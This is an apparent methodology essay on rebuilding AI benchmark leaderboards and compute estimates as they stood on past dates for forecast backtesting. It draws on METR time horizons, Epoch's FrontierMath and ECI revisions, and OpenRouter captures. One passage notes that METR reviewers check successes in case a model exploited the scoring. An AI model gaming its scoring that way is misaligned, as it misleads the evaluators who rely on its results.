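A replacement compiled later is a poor substitute for the original. *Reviving Papers with Code*, by nielz_r, describes an attempt by a member of Hugging Face's open-source team to rebuild Papers with Code. AI agents extract results from papers and he verifies them, but at the time of writing he had covered only high-impact papers he knew had set records. Choosing papers this way is sensible for finding today's best scores, but in a backtest it would be hindsight selection, because a paper's influence becomes clear only after publication.

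### Finding and reading the copies

The usual starting point is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages with the time of capture. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) used it to track privacy policies, which, like leaderboards, change without announcement. Because pages move, the study also searched archived sitemaps for earlier addresses. OpenAI's privacy policy, for example, had once been in a different directory. The study's program retried a failed download up to three times, five seconds apart, then removed files that still contained no valid page. It kept only the first of any identical copies, with its timestamp. For a leaderboard, the date of the last identical copy is also worth recording, because it shows how long the values stayed the same.

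An archived leaderboard page may look complete but contain no scores, because many leaderboards load their numbers from a separate file. The tester then has to look for archived copies of that file. If the leaderboard's maintainers store their results in a code repository or a public dataset, its change history may contain every earlier version. A change can be dated earlier than the day its author uploaded it, so it is useful to check the date against an archived page.

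Model cards (the documents developers publish with a model) and papers supply some of the scores that are still missing. These scores need a separate label, because developers choose how to elicit their models' performance. Scores from papers also need the paper's version number, because a paper can be revised after it is first published.

The tester should extract every row from each copy, not just the top few, and record the model's name exactly as printed, the benchmark version, the settings and who ran the test. The tester should match names across copies only after recording them, so that a wrong match can be corrected without returning to the archive.

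### The table and the query

Each row of the table records one value of a model's score and three dates: when the model was released, when the score was first published, and when this value took effect. When a score changes, the tester adds a new row and keeps the old one.

For example, the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's first estimate for that model. Another post, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, reports that the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes on 29 January 2026, when METR enlarged its set of tasks. The table shows two models up to the end of February 2026; METR's correction in March would add more rows. In the table, x stands for Gemini 3 Pro's first published horizon, whose value doesn't matter here.

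| Model | Released | Score first published | Value applies from | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 289 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 29 Jan 2026 | 320 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 3 Feb 2026 | x |

The query for a date T is short:

```
leaderboard_on(T):
    known = all rows whose "value applies from" date is on or before T
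    for each combination of model, benchmark and settings in known:
        latest = the row with the latest "value applies from" date
        if latest is not marked "withdrawn":
            add latest to the result
    return the result
```

For 1 January 2026, the query returns one row, Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. For 1 February, it returns the same model at 320 minutes, and from 3 February it also returns Gemini 3 Pro. Filtering by release date would have included Gemini 3 Pro on 1 January. The query ignores release dates, although the forecasting method needs them to place each model on the time axis. If a leaderboard removes a score, the tester has to add a row marked "withdrawn", or the query will keep returning the old value.

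Epidemiologists use the same design. In the data format that CMU Delphi built for COVID forecasting, each row has a place, the day it describes and a version date, and no two rows may share all three. The software warns users who request the newest version in an archive, because more updates with that version date may still arrive. AI scores have a similar problem if a forecast and a new result share a date and nobody knows which came first. Querying the leaderboard as of the day before the forecast avoids this.

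### A marketplace rebuilt from 437 captures

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) carried out a large reconstruction of this kind in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. To measure how fast AI models lose market share, they needed a history of each model's usage and capability. For usage, they took 437 Internet Archive captures, from November 2023 to October 2026, of the rankings on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers. For the last 22 weeks, they used OpenRouter's official data service because the archived pages no longer contained the full table. For capability, they used monthly captures, starting in April 2024, of the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models through a common set of tests. Adding data from the company's own service in October 2026 gave them 77,531 observations of 785 model versions.

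OpenRouter's pages sometimes showed usage for a week and sometimes for a day. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues divided the table's totals for the five largest models by the weekly totals in a chart saved with the same page. A ratio near one meant the table was weekly, and a ratio near one-seventh meant it was daily. Anyone rebuilding a leaderboard could similarly use a few well-known models to check whether a column's meaning changed between captures.

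Zhang and colleagues next matched OpenRouter's names for models with those of Artificial Analysis. They removed dates and variant labels from the names, then matched models by developer and the remaining words. They checked every match among the 300 largest models by hand and used a file of manual corrections for the rest. The matched models accounted for 73% of usage in the first half of 2024 and between 81% and 97% in each later half-year. Most of the remaining usage came from small models that Artificial Analysis had not tested and from models that hobbyists and other users had modified.

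A backtester would have to change some of these rules. Zhang and colleagues merge a model's reasoning-effort settings into one product, which makes sense for sales because the settings share a price. But more effort can raise a benchmark score, so each setting needs its own entry on a leaderboard. They also link models that OpenRouter first offered under code names to the versions that developers later announced. Forecasters could see only the code name before the announcement, so an as-of table needs a publication date for the link between the two names, just as it does for a score.

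Zhang and colleagues checked the reconstruction against OpenRouter's official figures. The median ratio between the two sets of weekly totals was 1.02, and the logarithms of the models' weekly shares had a correlation of 0.92. They count 91 overlapping weeks from January 2025 to May 2026, but that period has little more than 70 weeks, so either the count or the dates must be wrong.

A second comparison used the official figures for usage by category. For the ten largest models each week, the correlation was 0.96 for the level of usage but only 0.73 for the weekly change. For the 50 largest, the correlation of weekly changes was 0.59, as expected when the official category lists omit smaller models. A reconstruction can therefore get the ranking right but still measure short-term movements poorly, which is a problem for indicators that react to changes. Longer windows probably help, since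 changes over eight weeks had a correlation of 0.81 for the 25 largest models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether bad name matches were driving their results. Doubtful matches accounted for 11% of matched usage. When the researchers dropped every model with a doubtful match, their estimate of how fast the leading models lose revenue share rose by less than a tenth. This is a good test for a backtester to copy because it measures how much matching errors change the final answer, which matters more than the number of errors.

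The resulting dataset is still not as-of data, which Zhang and colleagues did not need. They keep only the latest figures when several captures give category figures for the same model and week. They also assign each model one fixed capability value, estimated from all its scores up to October 2026, so the value attached to a model in 2024 partly reflects tests from 2026. A backtester can start from the same captures and list of names but has to store each capture's figures as separate rows.

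### Gaps between copies

Archives tend to have the fewest captures from the early years. For OpenRouter's list of models and prices, Zhang and colleagues found usable captures on 5 days in 2023, 15 in 2024, 93 in 2025 and 121 in 2026 up to October. The average gap between captures was more than three weeks in 2024 and two or three days in 2026.

If a score is missing from a capture of 3 May and present in the next one, on 27 May, it appeared between those dates. Zhang and colleagues date a price change to the first capture that shows it. Applied to scores, this rule cannot give a forecaster information too early, but in this example it could give it up to 24 days late. It would also make an indicator seem to give less warning in 2024 than in 2026 merely because the Internet Archive captured the page less often in 2024.

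Running the backtest twice can show how much the gaps between captures affect its results. The first run dates each score to the first capture that shows it, and the second to the day after the last capture without it. If the two runs lead to different conclusions, the captures are too sparse for that test. Other dated documents can narrow the interval. For example, a forum post that quotes a score proves that the score was public by the time of the post.

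Between two captures, the tester can carry the last value forward, as CMU Delphi's software does. After the final capture, a value carried forward is a guess. Users of the software who combine two archives with different end dates can leave the missing period blank, and for a fast-changing leaderboard a blank is usually better than a stale number. The specification could limit how old a usable copy can be. Zhang and colleagues use an eight-week cap in a related calculation of how often prices change.

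### How long METR's results took to appear

Publication delays can be long even when no capture is missing. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added the model's time horizon on 3 February 2026, 77 days later. The delay was 55 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, and 25 days for Claude Opus 4.5. METR published the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day of its release.

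METR says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff try out the model on a small set of tasks and choose its tools. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total, and reviewers check suspicious successes in case the model exploited the scoring. With access before release, METR can finish by launch day, so the delay between a model's release and its result depends partly on whether the developer arranges early access. METR also tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. Assuming a 30-day delay for every model would make Gemini 3 Pro's horizon available 47 days too early and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 30 days too late.

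The log needs checking because METR put the page online on 6 February 2026, so earlier entries must refer to results it had published elsewhere. The 19 December 2025 entry for Claude Opus 4.5 fits the other evidence. The LessWrong post quotes a statement in which METR called the model's horizon the highest it had published so far and said it was still evaluating other recent models. Results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 followed in February.

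Other entries are less reliable. The log's date for GPT-5, 6 August 2025, is probably a day early, because OpenAI released the model on 7 August and METR's policy is to publish a horizon only once a model is public. The log lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet under 4 April 2025, but the current version of the paper that Kwa and colleagues published in March includes the model. A tester can check the March version to see whether the model was already in it.

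GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has two entries, dated 19 November 2025 and 3 February 2026. The second probably records its result on the enlarged set of tasks. A program that kept only the later date would omit the model from forecasts dated in the 76 days after its horizon became public.

The log also has gaps. It has no entry for 29 January 2026, when METR enlarged the set of tasks and raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. *tdko's Shortform* mentions METR horizons of 39 minutes for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4, but neither model appears in the log. Such posts are useful for finding omissions, though the tester should then look for METR's original announcement.

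A second database may not be an independent source. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so agreement between the two does not confirm a value. An archived copy of Epoch's page could still show that a time horizon was public by the date of the capture.

### Forecast dates before the measure existed

METR's time-horizon curve starts in 2019, but the earliest entry in its log is for 6 March 2025, so a query for time horizons as of any earlier date returns nothing. This is the extreme case of a back-filled series, and archives cannot fill the gap because the series did not exist before then.

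The first points also depend heavily on tasks that METR wrote later. Kwa and colleagues report that GPT-2 succeeded on 40% of the shortest tasks and give no results for it on the two sets of longer tasks. GPT-3 succeeded on 65% of the shortest tasks and none of the longer ones. Nobody in 2020 could have worked out these horizons from published benchmark scores.

A tester can exclude forecast dates before March 2025. This restricts the backtest to data available at each forecast date, but leaves few forecasts to test. For example, if the forecast distance is 12 months and the tester is working in December 2026, the usable monthly dates run from 1 April to 1 December 2025. The nine forecasts together cover only 20 months, which is too short for two non-overlapping 12-month periods.

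The test can go back further if it uses an indicator that already existed, such as Artificial Analysis's scores, for which monthly captures are available from April 2024. METR's horizons can still serve as the outcome, as in the example specification, because the as-of rule applies only to inputs. The tester has to avoid choosing an indicator because it later turned out to be informative. One defence is to require evidence that people were using it at the time, such as citations in forecasts of the period. Even then, nobody in 2024 could have stated a forecast in terms of METR's horizon, so a success would show only that the indicator contained useful information about later progress, not that someone would have made the right forecast.

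The remaining choice is to use the back-filled values and label the result hypothetical. The test then shows what a trend line would have predicted in 2023 if METR's tasks had existed. This is a reasonable way to study whether the growth rate has been stable, but it can't measure how much warning anyone would have had. Hypothetical results should have their own table, because if they are averaged with real as-of results, the many early dates can outweigh the few valid ones.

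The result from the valid dates is the best main result, even if there are few such dates. An older indicator is worth adding if the specification requires events from before 2025. The hypothetical version is useful mostly for comparison.

### Models that nobody tested

The record is still incomplete after March 2025 because METR does not test every model, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones. As of May 2026, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR publishes horizons only for public models, so models that developers use only internally are also missing. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also covers public models. Before testing a model with downloadable weights, METR has to find a company that can run it reliably without storing METR's private tasks.

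The example specification defines an event by the longest time horizon of any model. In practice this means any model that METR has tested, and the specification should include that restriction. The longest measured horizon may be shorter than the longest true one, and the gap can change from month to month.

Testing schedules can also create false signals. METR's log has no additions between 19 December 2025 and 3 February 2026, followed by entries for three models in two days. A monthly count of new results would have jumped in February, although all three models were released in 2025. Sorting by release date removes the jump, but it requires results that were not yet public in December.

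The tester can partly remedy this by listing, for each forecast date, the models that were available but had no score. The indicator can then be run twice, once without these models and once assuming that each equalled the best tested model. An alarm that appears in only one run depends on how the untested models are treated, not just on measured progress. A broad source such as Artificial Analysis, where Zhang and colleagues found 785 model versions, helps in making the list. Most of those versions were never near the frontier, but METR's log lists only about 20 models from March 2025 to May 2026.

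The list of available models has to come from dated copies too. When Zhang and colleagues collected retirement dates, Google's page no longer listed models that the company had withdrawn before November 2025, including the whole Gemini 1.5 family. A list of 2024 models built from today's page would leave out Google's main models of that year.

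## When benchmarks and indices are revised afterwards

The as-of table records when each score changed, but the tester also needs to know why. Sometimes a benchmark's maintainers fix a mistake or replace the test with a new version. A model's published score can also change when its own results have not, either because it is a rating that depends on which other models are in the pool or because it is an index that the maintainers recalculate from all their data.

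### Corrected errors

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are sparse. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so a tester who lacks an uncorrected value may be able to recompute it from a saved copy of the earlier code.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, on 12 June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

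On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Forecasters had previously worked with much lower error rates. In an earlier article, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate.

The error rate affects how good a score looks, because even a perfect solver will usually fail a problem with a wrong answer key. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the Epoch Capabilities Index rescales such scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For the old version of Tiers 1–3, Epoch uses an error rate of 43%, so a score of 40% becomes 40/57, or 70%. Under the earlier estimate of 10%, it would have been 40/90, or 44%. A backtest with a forecast date before May 2026 can't use the 70% figure, so the as-of table needs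 dated rows for error rates as well as scores.

*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator backlist, reports that the update raised scores but left rankings broadly similar. An indicator based on rankings would hardly have changed, but a program that added the new scores to the old series could have recorded a jump in June 2026 without any new model. Epoch kept the old version online and rescored a selection of models, so some models may have only an old score. More corrections are likely, since Epoch has a benchmark auditing initiative (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

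### Linking two versions of a test

Some revisions change the scale itself. To compare results across two versions of a test, the tester needs models with scores on both. The usual link is a straight line:

g(new) = a + b × g(old)

Here g is a transformation of the scores, such as the logarithm. The intercept a shifts every model's transformed score by the same amount, while the slope b stretches or compresses the differences between models. If b is 1, the revision may change levels but not the growth rate.

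Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted this line to seven models that have time horizons on both the original and the enlarged version of METR's task set. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so two models whose horizons differ tenfold on the old version would differ about sixteenfold on the new one.

The slope also changes the apparent speed of progress. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months on the old version, so its base-2 logarithm rises by 1/7 a month. On the new version, with the same models and release dates, the logarithm rises by 1.206/7 a month, and the doubling time is 7/1.206, or about 5.8 months. Across Costa's 95% interval, the new doubling time ranges from 5.0 to 6.9 months.

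The example specification given earlier has this problem. It defines an event as sixfold growth in 12 months, compared with a long-run trend of 3.4-fold from METR's first version, but takes its outcomes from METR's figures of December 2026. With a slope of 1.206, the same trend would be about 4.4-fold a year on the enlarged set of tasks. Sixfold growth would then be 22% faster than the trend, measured in doublings per year, instead of the 47% the analyst intended. The analyst should set the threshold on the version that supplies the outcomes. The much longer tasks in METR's results of November 2026 may need a separate link.

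### How far to trust the slope

Costa's sample of seven models is very small. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model produced the result. But the 95% interval only just excludes 1. Costa calculates that, with a sample like this, the slope must differ from 1 by about 25% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models, assuming the same noise and spread of scores, though fewer might be enough if testers chose models from across the old range. The chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Costa found was 63%. Statistically significant results from samples with this little power tend to overstate the effect, so the true slope may well be closer to 1.

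Costa used ordinary least squares, which probably errs in the other direction because it treats the old horizons as exact, and random error in them makes the fitted slope too low. If such error accounted for 5% of the variation in the old values, the corrected slope would be about 1.206/0.95, or 1.27. The two versions also share tasks, so a lucky result on a shared task raises both horizons and pulls the slope towards 1. Costa acknowledges the first problem and says that a method allowing for error in both versions would be better.

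The slope may also reflect the combined effect of two revisions. Costa accessed the new horizons on 12 August 2026, after METR's March correction, while METR describes the old series as its original computations. The correction reduced recent horizons more than earlier ones, which on its own would lower the slope. The larger set of tasks alone may therefore have produced a slope above 1.206.

The choice of g can matter even more than the sample. Costa also linked MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, to MMLU-Pro, which has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. For the six models with scores on both, the slope was 1.312 on raw percentages, 1.984 on their logarithms, and 0.976 on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Depending on the scale, an analyst could therefore report that the new test nearly doubles the growth rate or leaves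 it almost unchanged.

The logit is a natural choice for percentages because it has no upper or lower limit, but a slope near 1 is weak evidence that the two tests have equivalent scales. With six models, Costa's statistical test had only a 6% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed, compared with 5% for a test that finds differences at random.

The as-of rule also applies to the link between old-version and new-version scores. A backtest can estimate this link only from models whose scores on both versions were public by the forecast date, and there may be very few of these just after a new version appears. If the maintainers had already published new-version scores for some older models, the tester can use those directly and link only the rest. The forecast's uncertainty must include the uncertainty in the link's slope.

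Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52 come from METR's time-horizon programme. A single change in METR's method can therefore alter most of the evidence at once.

### Ratings that depend on the pool

Only the differences between Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings matter, so the publisher has to set their overall level by convention. Suppose a site lists ten models and keeps their average rating at 1,000. If two new models join at 1,300, the average rises to 1,050. The site then subtracts 50 points from every rating, which lowers the ratings of the original ten models even though they haven't lost any votes.

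The tester can remove such shifts by comparing two models within the same archived table. A suitable indicator would be the best model's lead over a named reference model. A 100-point lead means the same chance of winning a vote wherever the site sets the average rating. The difference between a rating in a 2024 table and one in a 2026 table can be read as a chance of winning only if both tables have the same anchor.

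Differences within a table can also change because visitors' questions change. Costa describes the site as measuring perceived usefulness as the mix of prompts changes. If visitors start asking more coding questions, a model that is good at coding may rise relative to the others even if none of the models change. An as-of backtest therefore needs the whole table as published on each forecast date.

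### An index fitted to all the data at once

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can change an old model's value in a less obvious way. Ho and colleagues use this formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

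Because the fit estimates C and D together, a benchmark added in 2026 can change the value of a 2023 model that nobody has run on it. Take three models, with every slope fixed at 1:

- The reference model, whose capability is set to 0, scores 50% on benchmark E. A second model scores 73% on E, which puts its capability at 1.
- The second model scores 50% on benchmark B, so B's difficulty is also 1.
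- An old model from 2023 has only one score, 27% on B. This puts it one unit below B's difficulty, at 0.

In 2026, testers run the reference model and the second model on a new benchmark, and both score 50%. That suggests they are equally capable, while E suggests a gap of one unit. The new fit falls between the two, lowering the second model to about 0.5. B's difficulty falls too, because the second model scored 50% there. This lowers the old model to about −0.5, even though its only score is still 27%. Epoch AI acknowledges that values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed.

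The scale also has to be set by convention. Multiplying all the slopes by k and dividing every capability and difficulty by k leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a backtest with an earlier forecast date needs a different anchor.

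### How much the values have changed

For well-known models, the index seems fairly stable. Ho and colleagues list capabilities for 17 notable models, including the two current anchors. A straight line through those anchors converts their numbers to today's scale, and the other 15 models then fall within 2.5 points of the values that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. GPT-4, for example, converts to 125.0, and its September value was 126.2. A difference of 2.5 points is about two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

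The values for less prominent models have changed much more since then. The table compares the September values with those in Epoch AI's *Baichuan2-13B*. That page is undated, but it must be later because it lists a best score of 173, which is higher than any value in the September data.

| Model | Release | ECI, 1 September 2026 | ECI, later page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | 111.8 | 103 |
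| Qwen-7B | 28 September 2023 | 106.3 | 90 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 6 September 2023 | 102.6 | 92 |

Qwen-7B fell 16 points and dropped below Baichuan2-13B. Its new value is outside the 90% interval Epoch gave in September (96.2 to 112.3). Epoch calculated that interval by resampling the existing scores, so it could not account for a later change of method or for new benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a Bayesian model for the ECI on 4 November 2026. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It produces a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty instead of one best fit. New benchmark results may also have contributed to the fall in the three models' values, and the table alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

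Small technical choices can also affect the new index, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The statistical distribution Epoch uses can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces such scores with 99.9%. The choice of cut-off can make a considerable difference. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model's capability must be 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty for an expected score of 99.9%, but only 22 points above it for 99%.

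### Refitting at every forecast date

The remedy is to refit the index at each forecast date using only the results that were public by then, with the values they had at the time. The rules for including models have to be applied to the same data. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model, and a 2023 model with six scores today may have had only two on the forecast date. Ho and colleagues have published their code, and one fit usually takes several seconds at most, so refitting at 36 monthly dates should take only minutes. Most of the work is building the table of dated scores.

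Applying the Bayesian model from 2026 to the data available on a date in 2024 is a fair way to test whether the method works on old data, but nobody could have produced that forecast in 2024. If the backtest is specified to measure how useful the published index would have been to forecasters, the tester has to use the method in force on each date.

If the outcomes are METR's time horizons, the tester should also remove them from the inputs to the index, because Epoch includes METR Time Horizons among its 59 benchmarks. Otherwise the index would partly measure what it is supposed to predict, and METR's corrections would change both the index and the outcomes.

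Refitting removes later knowledge, but it also brings back the problems forecasters faced at the time. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and it is hard to estimate a benchmark's difficulty from scores near zero. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is four units below a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 1.8%, and one six units below has 0.2%. A little noise can hide that gap. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates at the end of the series, which a forecast depends on most, are therefore the most likely to change.

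The credit gap that Alessi and Detken tested has the same problem, because later data can change the estimated trend in lending. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, found that revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revisions came from re-estimating the trend at the end of the sample, and fewer came from corrections to the underlying statistics. A tester with a perfect archive of benchmark scores can still let later data into a backtest by pairing those scores with today's index values.

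Artificial Analysis has also rescaled its index, which combines results from a common set of tests. If a company only rescales an index, every new value is a + b times the old one, so a tester can find a and b from two models' old and new values, then check them on a third model. If the third model clearly doesn't fit, the company has probably also changed the tests or their weights, and the tester needs the underlying scores to rebuild the old version.

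### When a later snapshot is legitimate

Some studies apply one recent snapshot of an index to the whole period. This is the right choice for describing history, because later results help show how capable the old models were. Epoch's September analysis fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 earlier record-setters without reasoning. Capability rose by 14 points a year along the first line and 6 along the second. The analysis does not show that a forecaster in early 2025 could have measured the same acceleration.

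The unrounded slopes have a ratio of about 2.2, which is above the threshold of two. Ho and colleagues' detector found a ratio of 1.95, just below it. The two ratios are only loosely comparable, because Epoch AI sorted the models by type instead of letting the fit choose a breakpoint. An earlier Epoch analysis put the change in April 2024 and found a pace of about 8 points a year before it and 15 afterwards, a ratio of about 1.9. The same history can therefore fall on either side of a fixed threshold, depending on the version and the method.

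Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to a backtest. It fits several curves to four measures of capability, compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit, and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. If the early capability values were estimated using later benchmarks as well, this is a pseudo-out-of-sample test, which can still help choose between a straight line and an accelerating curve.

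A later snapshot can also supply the outcomes, but the tester then has to decide which one to use.

### Which version should supply the outcome

If a forecast specifies which version of the outcome counts, it should be scored on that version. In Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the answer is the highest score that Epoch reports at the end of the year, even if Epoch revises its method. If the meaning of the scores changes, whoever settles the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Most of the answer ranges are five points wide, so a revision could move the result into an adjacent range, which means that people betting on the question are partly forecasting Epoch's choice of method.

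Many forecasts don't say which version of a benchmark or index they refer to. Scoring them against the first published value is attractive because that value never changes and people would have used it to judge the forecast at the time. But it preserves errors that the maintainers later corrected. For example, a forecast that some model would reach 60% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 could hardly have come true on the old version, because Epoch now treats 57% as the highest achievable score on that version.

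The latest value avoids that problem but may use a different scale. If someone correctly forecast a seven-month doubling time on METR's first version, the forecast would look too slow on the second, where Costa's slope gives 5.8 months. A sensible default is to accept corrections of errors but keep the version the forecaster used. METR's first version covers models up to November 2025, so it can supply outcomes until then. After that, the tester needs a link between the two versions, and the score should include the link's uncertainty.

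The tester can avoid the question of scale by converting an index forecast into a score on a particular benchmark. The formula σ(α(C − D)) gives this score, where C is the forecast capability and α and D are the values fitted at the forecast date. Anyone can then compare the prediction with a later model's actual score. This works only while the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for new models, and the comparison can still be misleading if a model is unusually good at one kind of task.

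Epoch's trend line, fitted to the September data, reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0. The later best score of 173 is inside that interval, but the line does not reach 173 until March 2027. Progress may have been faster than the trend, or the revised index may have stretched the scale at the top. Running the September method on the newer scores would distinguish between these explanations.

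## Recovering what was believed about training compute

For most closed models, which people can use but not download, the only public figures for training compute are outsiders' estimates, and new evidence can change them severalfold. A backtest that uses compute as an input has to recover what people believed about it on the forecast date and how unsure they were.

### Counting, timing and guessing

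If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, anyone can estimate the number of operations used in training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only those.

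A second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilization, the share of peak speed they actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, uses OpenAI's ImageGPT as an example. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 1.25e14 operations per second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1e21 operations. At 50%, the top of the typical range for large runs, it would be 1.35e22.

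Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method because utilization is usually a guess. In one analysis, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models. When a developer reports enough detail, the two methods can agree well. For Llama 2 70B, the hardware method gives 7.7e23 operations and the formula gives 8.4e23, according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

For many closed models neither method works, and outsiders infer compute from performance or cost. Epoch AI infers it from performance by fitting a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models with known compute. It then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method for its list of models trained with at least 1e25 operations, by hiding the known figures one at a time. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average,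 and five of the seven it shows were too high. The worst estimate was 4.6e24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0e24.

The method overestimates training compute when training techniques improve, because a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores, because that model came out later and the estimate would probably have been too high. It also made no estimates for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering.

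Training cost gives a rougher estimate of compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI converted this to a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 operations and recorded a value of 3.4e25.

Some compute estimates are based on other estimates. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4e24 operations if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 starts from the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which comes from benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns users to leave benchmark-derived estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark performance. Its database has a field for the estimation method, so a tester can filter out estimates derived directly from benchmark scores. But the tester may have to read the notes to identify estimates that depend on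 those scores indirectly, like the one for Claude Opus 4.

The definition of training compute has also become less clear. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining, the first and formerly dominant stage of training, at 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now use a lot of compute for later training and for generating artificial training data. If a large model generates the data for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the large model's training belongs in the smaller one's total. Two estimates for the same model can therefore differ simply because they include different parts of this compute.

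### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A speculative estimate of 1e25 FLOP therefore has a 90% interval from about 3e23 to 3e26. Each record has one label for compute, parameters and dataset size together, and it describes the most uncertain of the three. A well-documented compute figure may therefore look less certain than it is because the developer was vague about the data.

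The label also depends on which page the tester reads. The documentation gives the GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The list of models above 1e25 operations uses different labels, and it marks GPT-4's figure, 2.1e25, as "low-precision". The tester should save each label with its definition.

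### A database that keeps changing

Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the current definition of the confidence labels to 19 June 2024. A copy of the *Epoch Database Guide* saved in May 2024 describes the field as a record of how confident the staff were and doesn't define the labels as 90% intervals, so a tester with a forecast date in early 2024 can't simply apply the factors of 3, 10 and 31. The changelog covers only the documentation, so it doesn't show when the estimate for a particular model changed.

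The 2024 guide lists a "last modified" date for every row, which the software updates automatically. A researcher can use it to confirm that a row has not changed since the forecast date, but not to find out which value changed or what it was before. A November 2026 copy of the documentation does not list the field, though older data files may still contain it.

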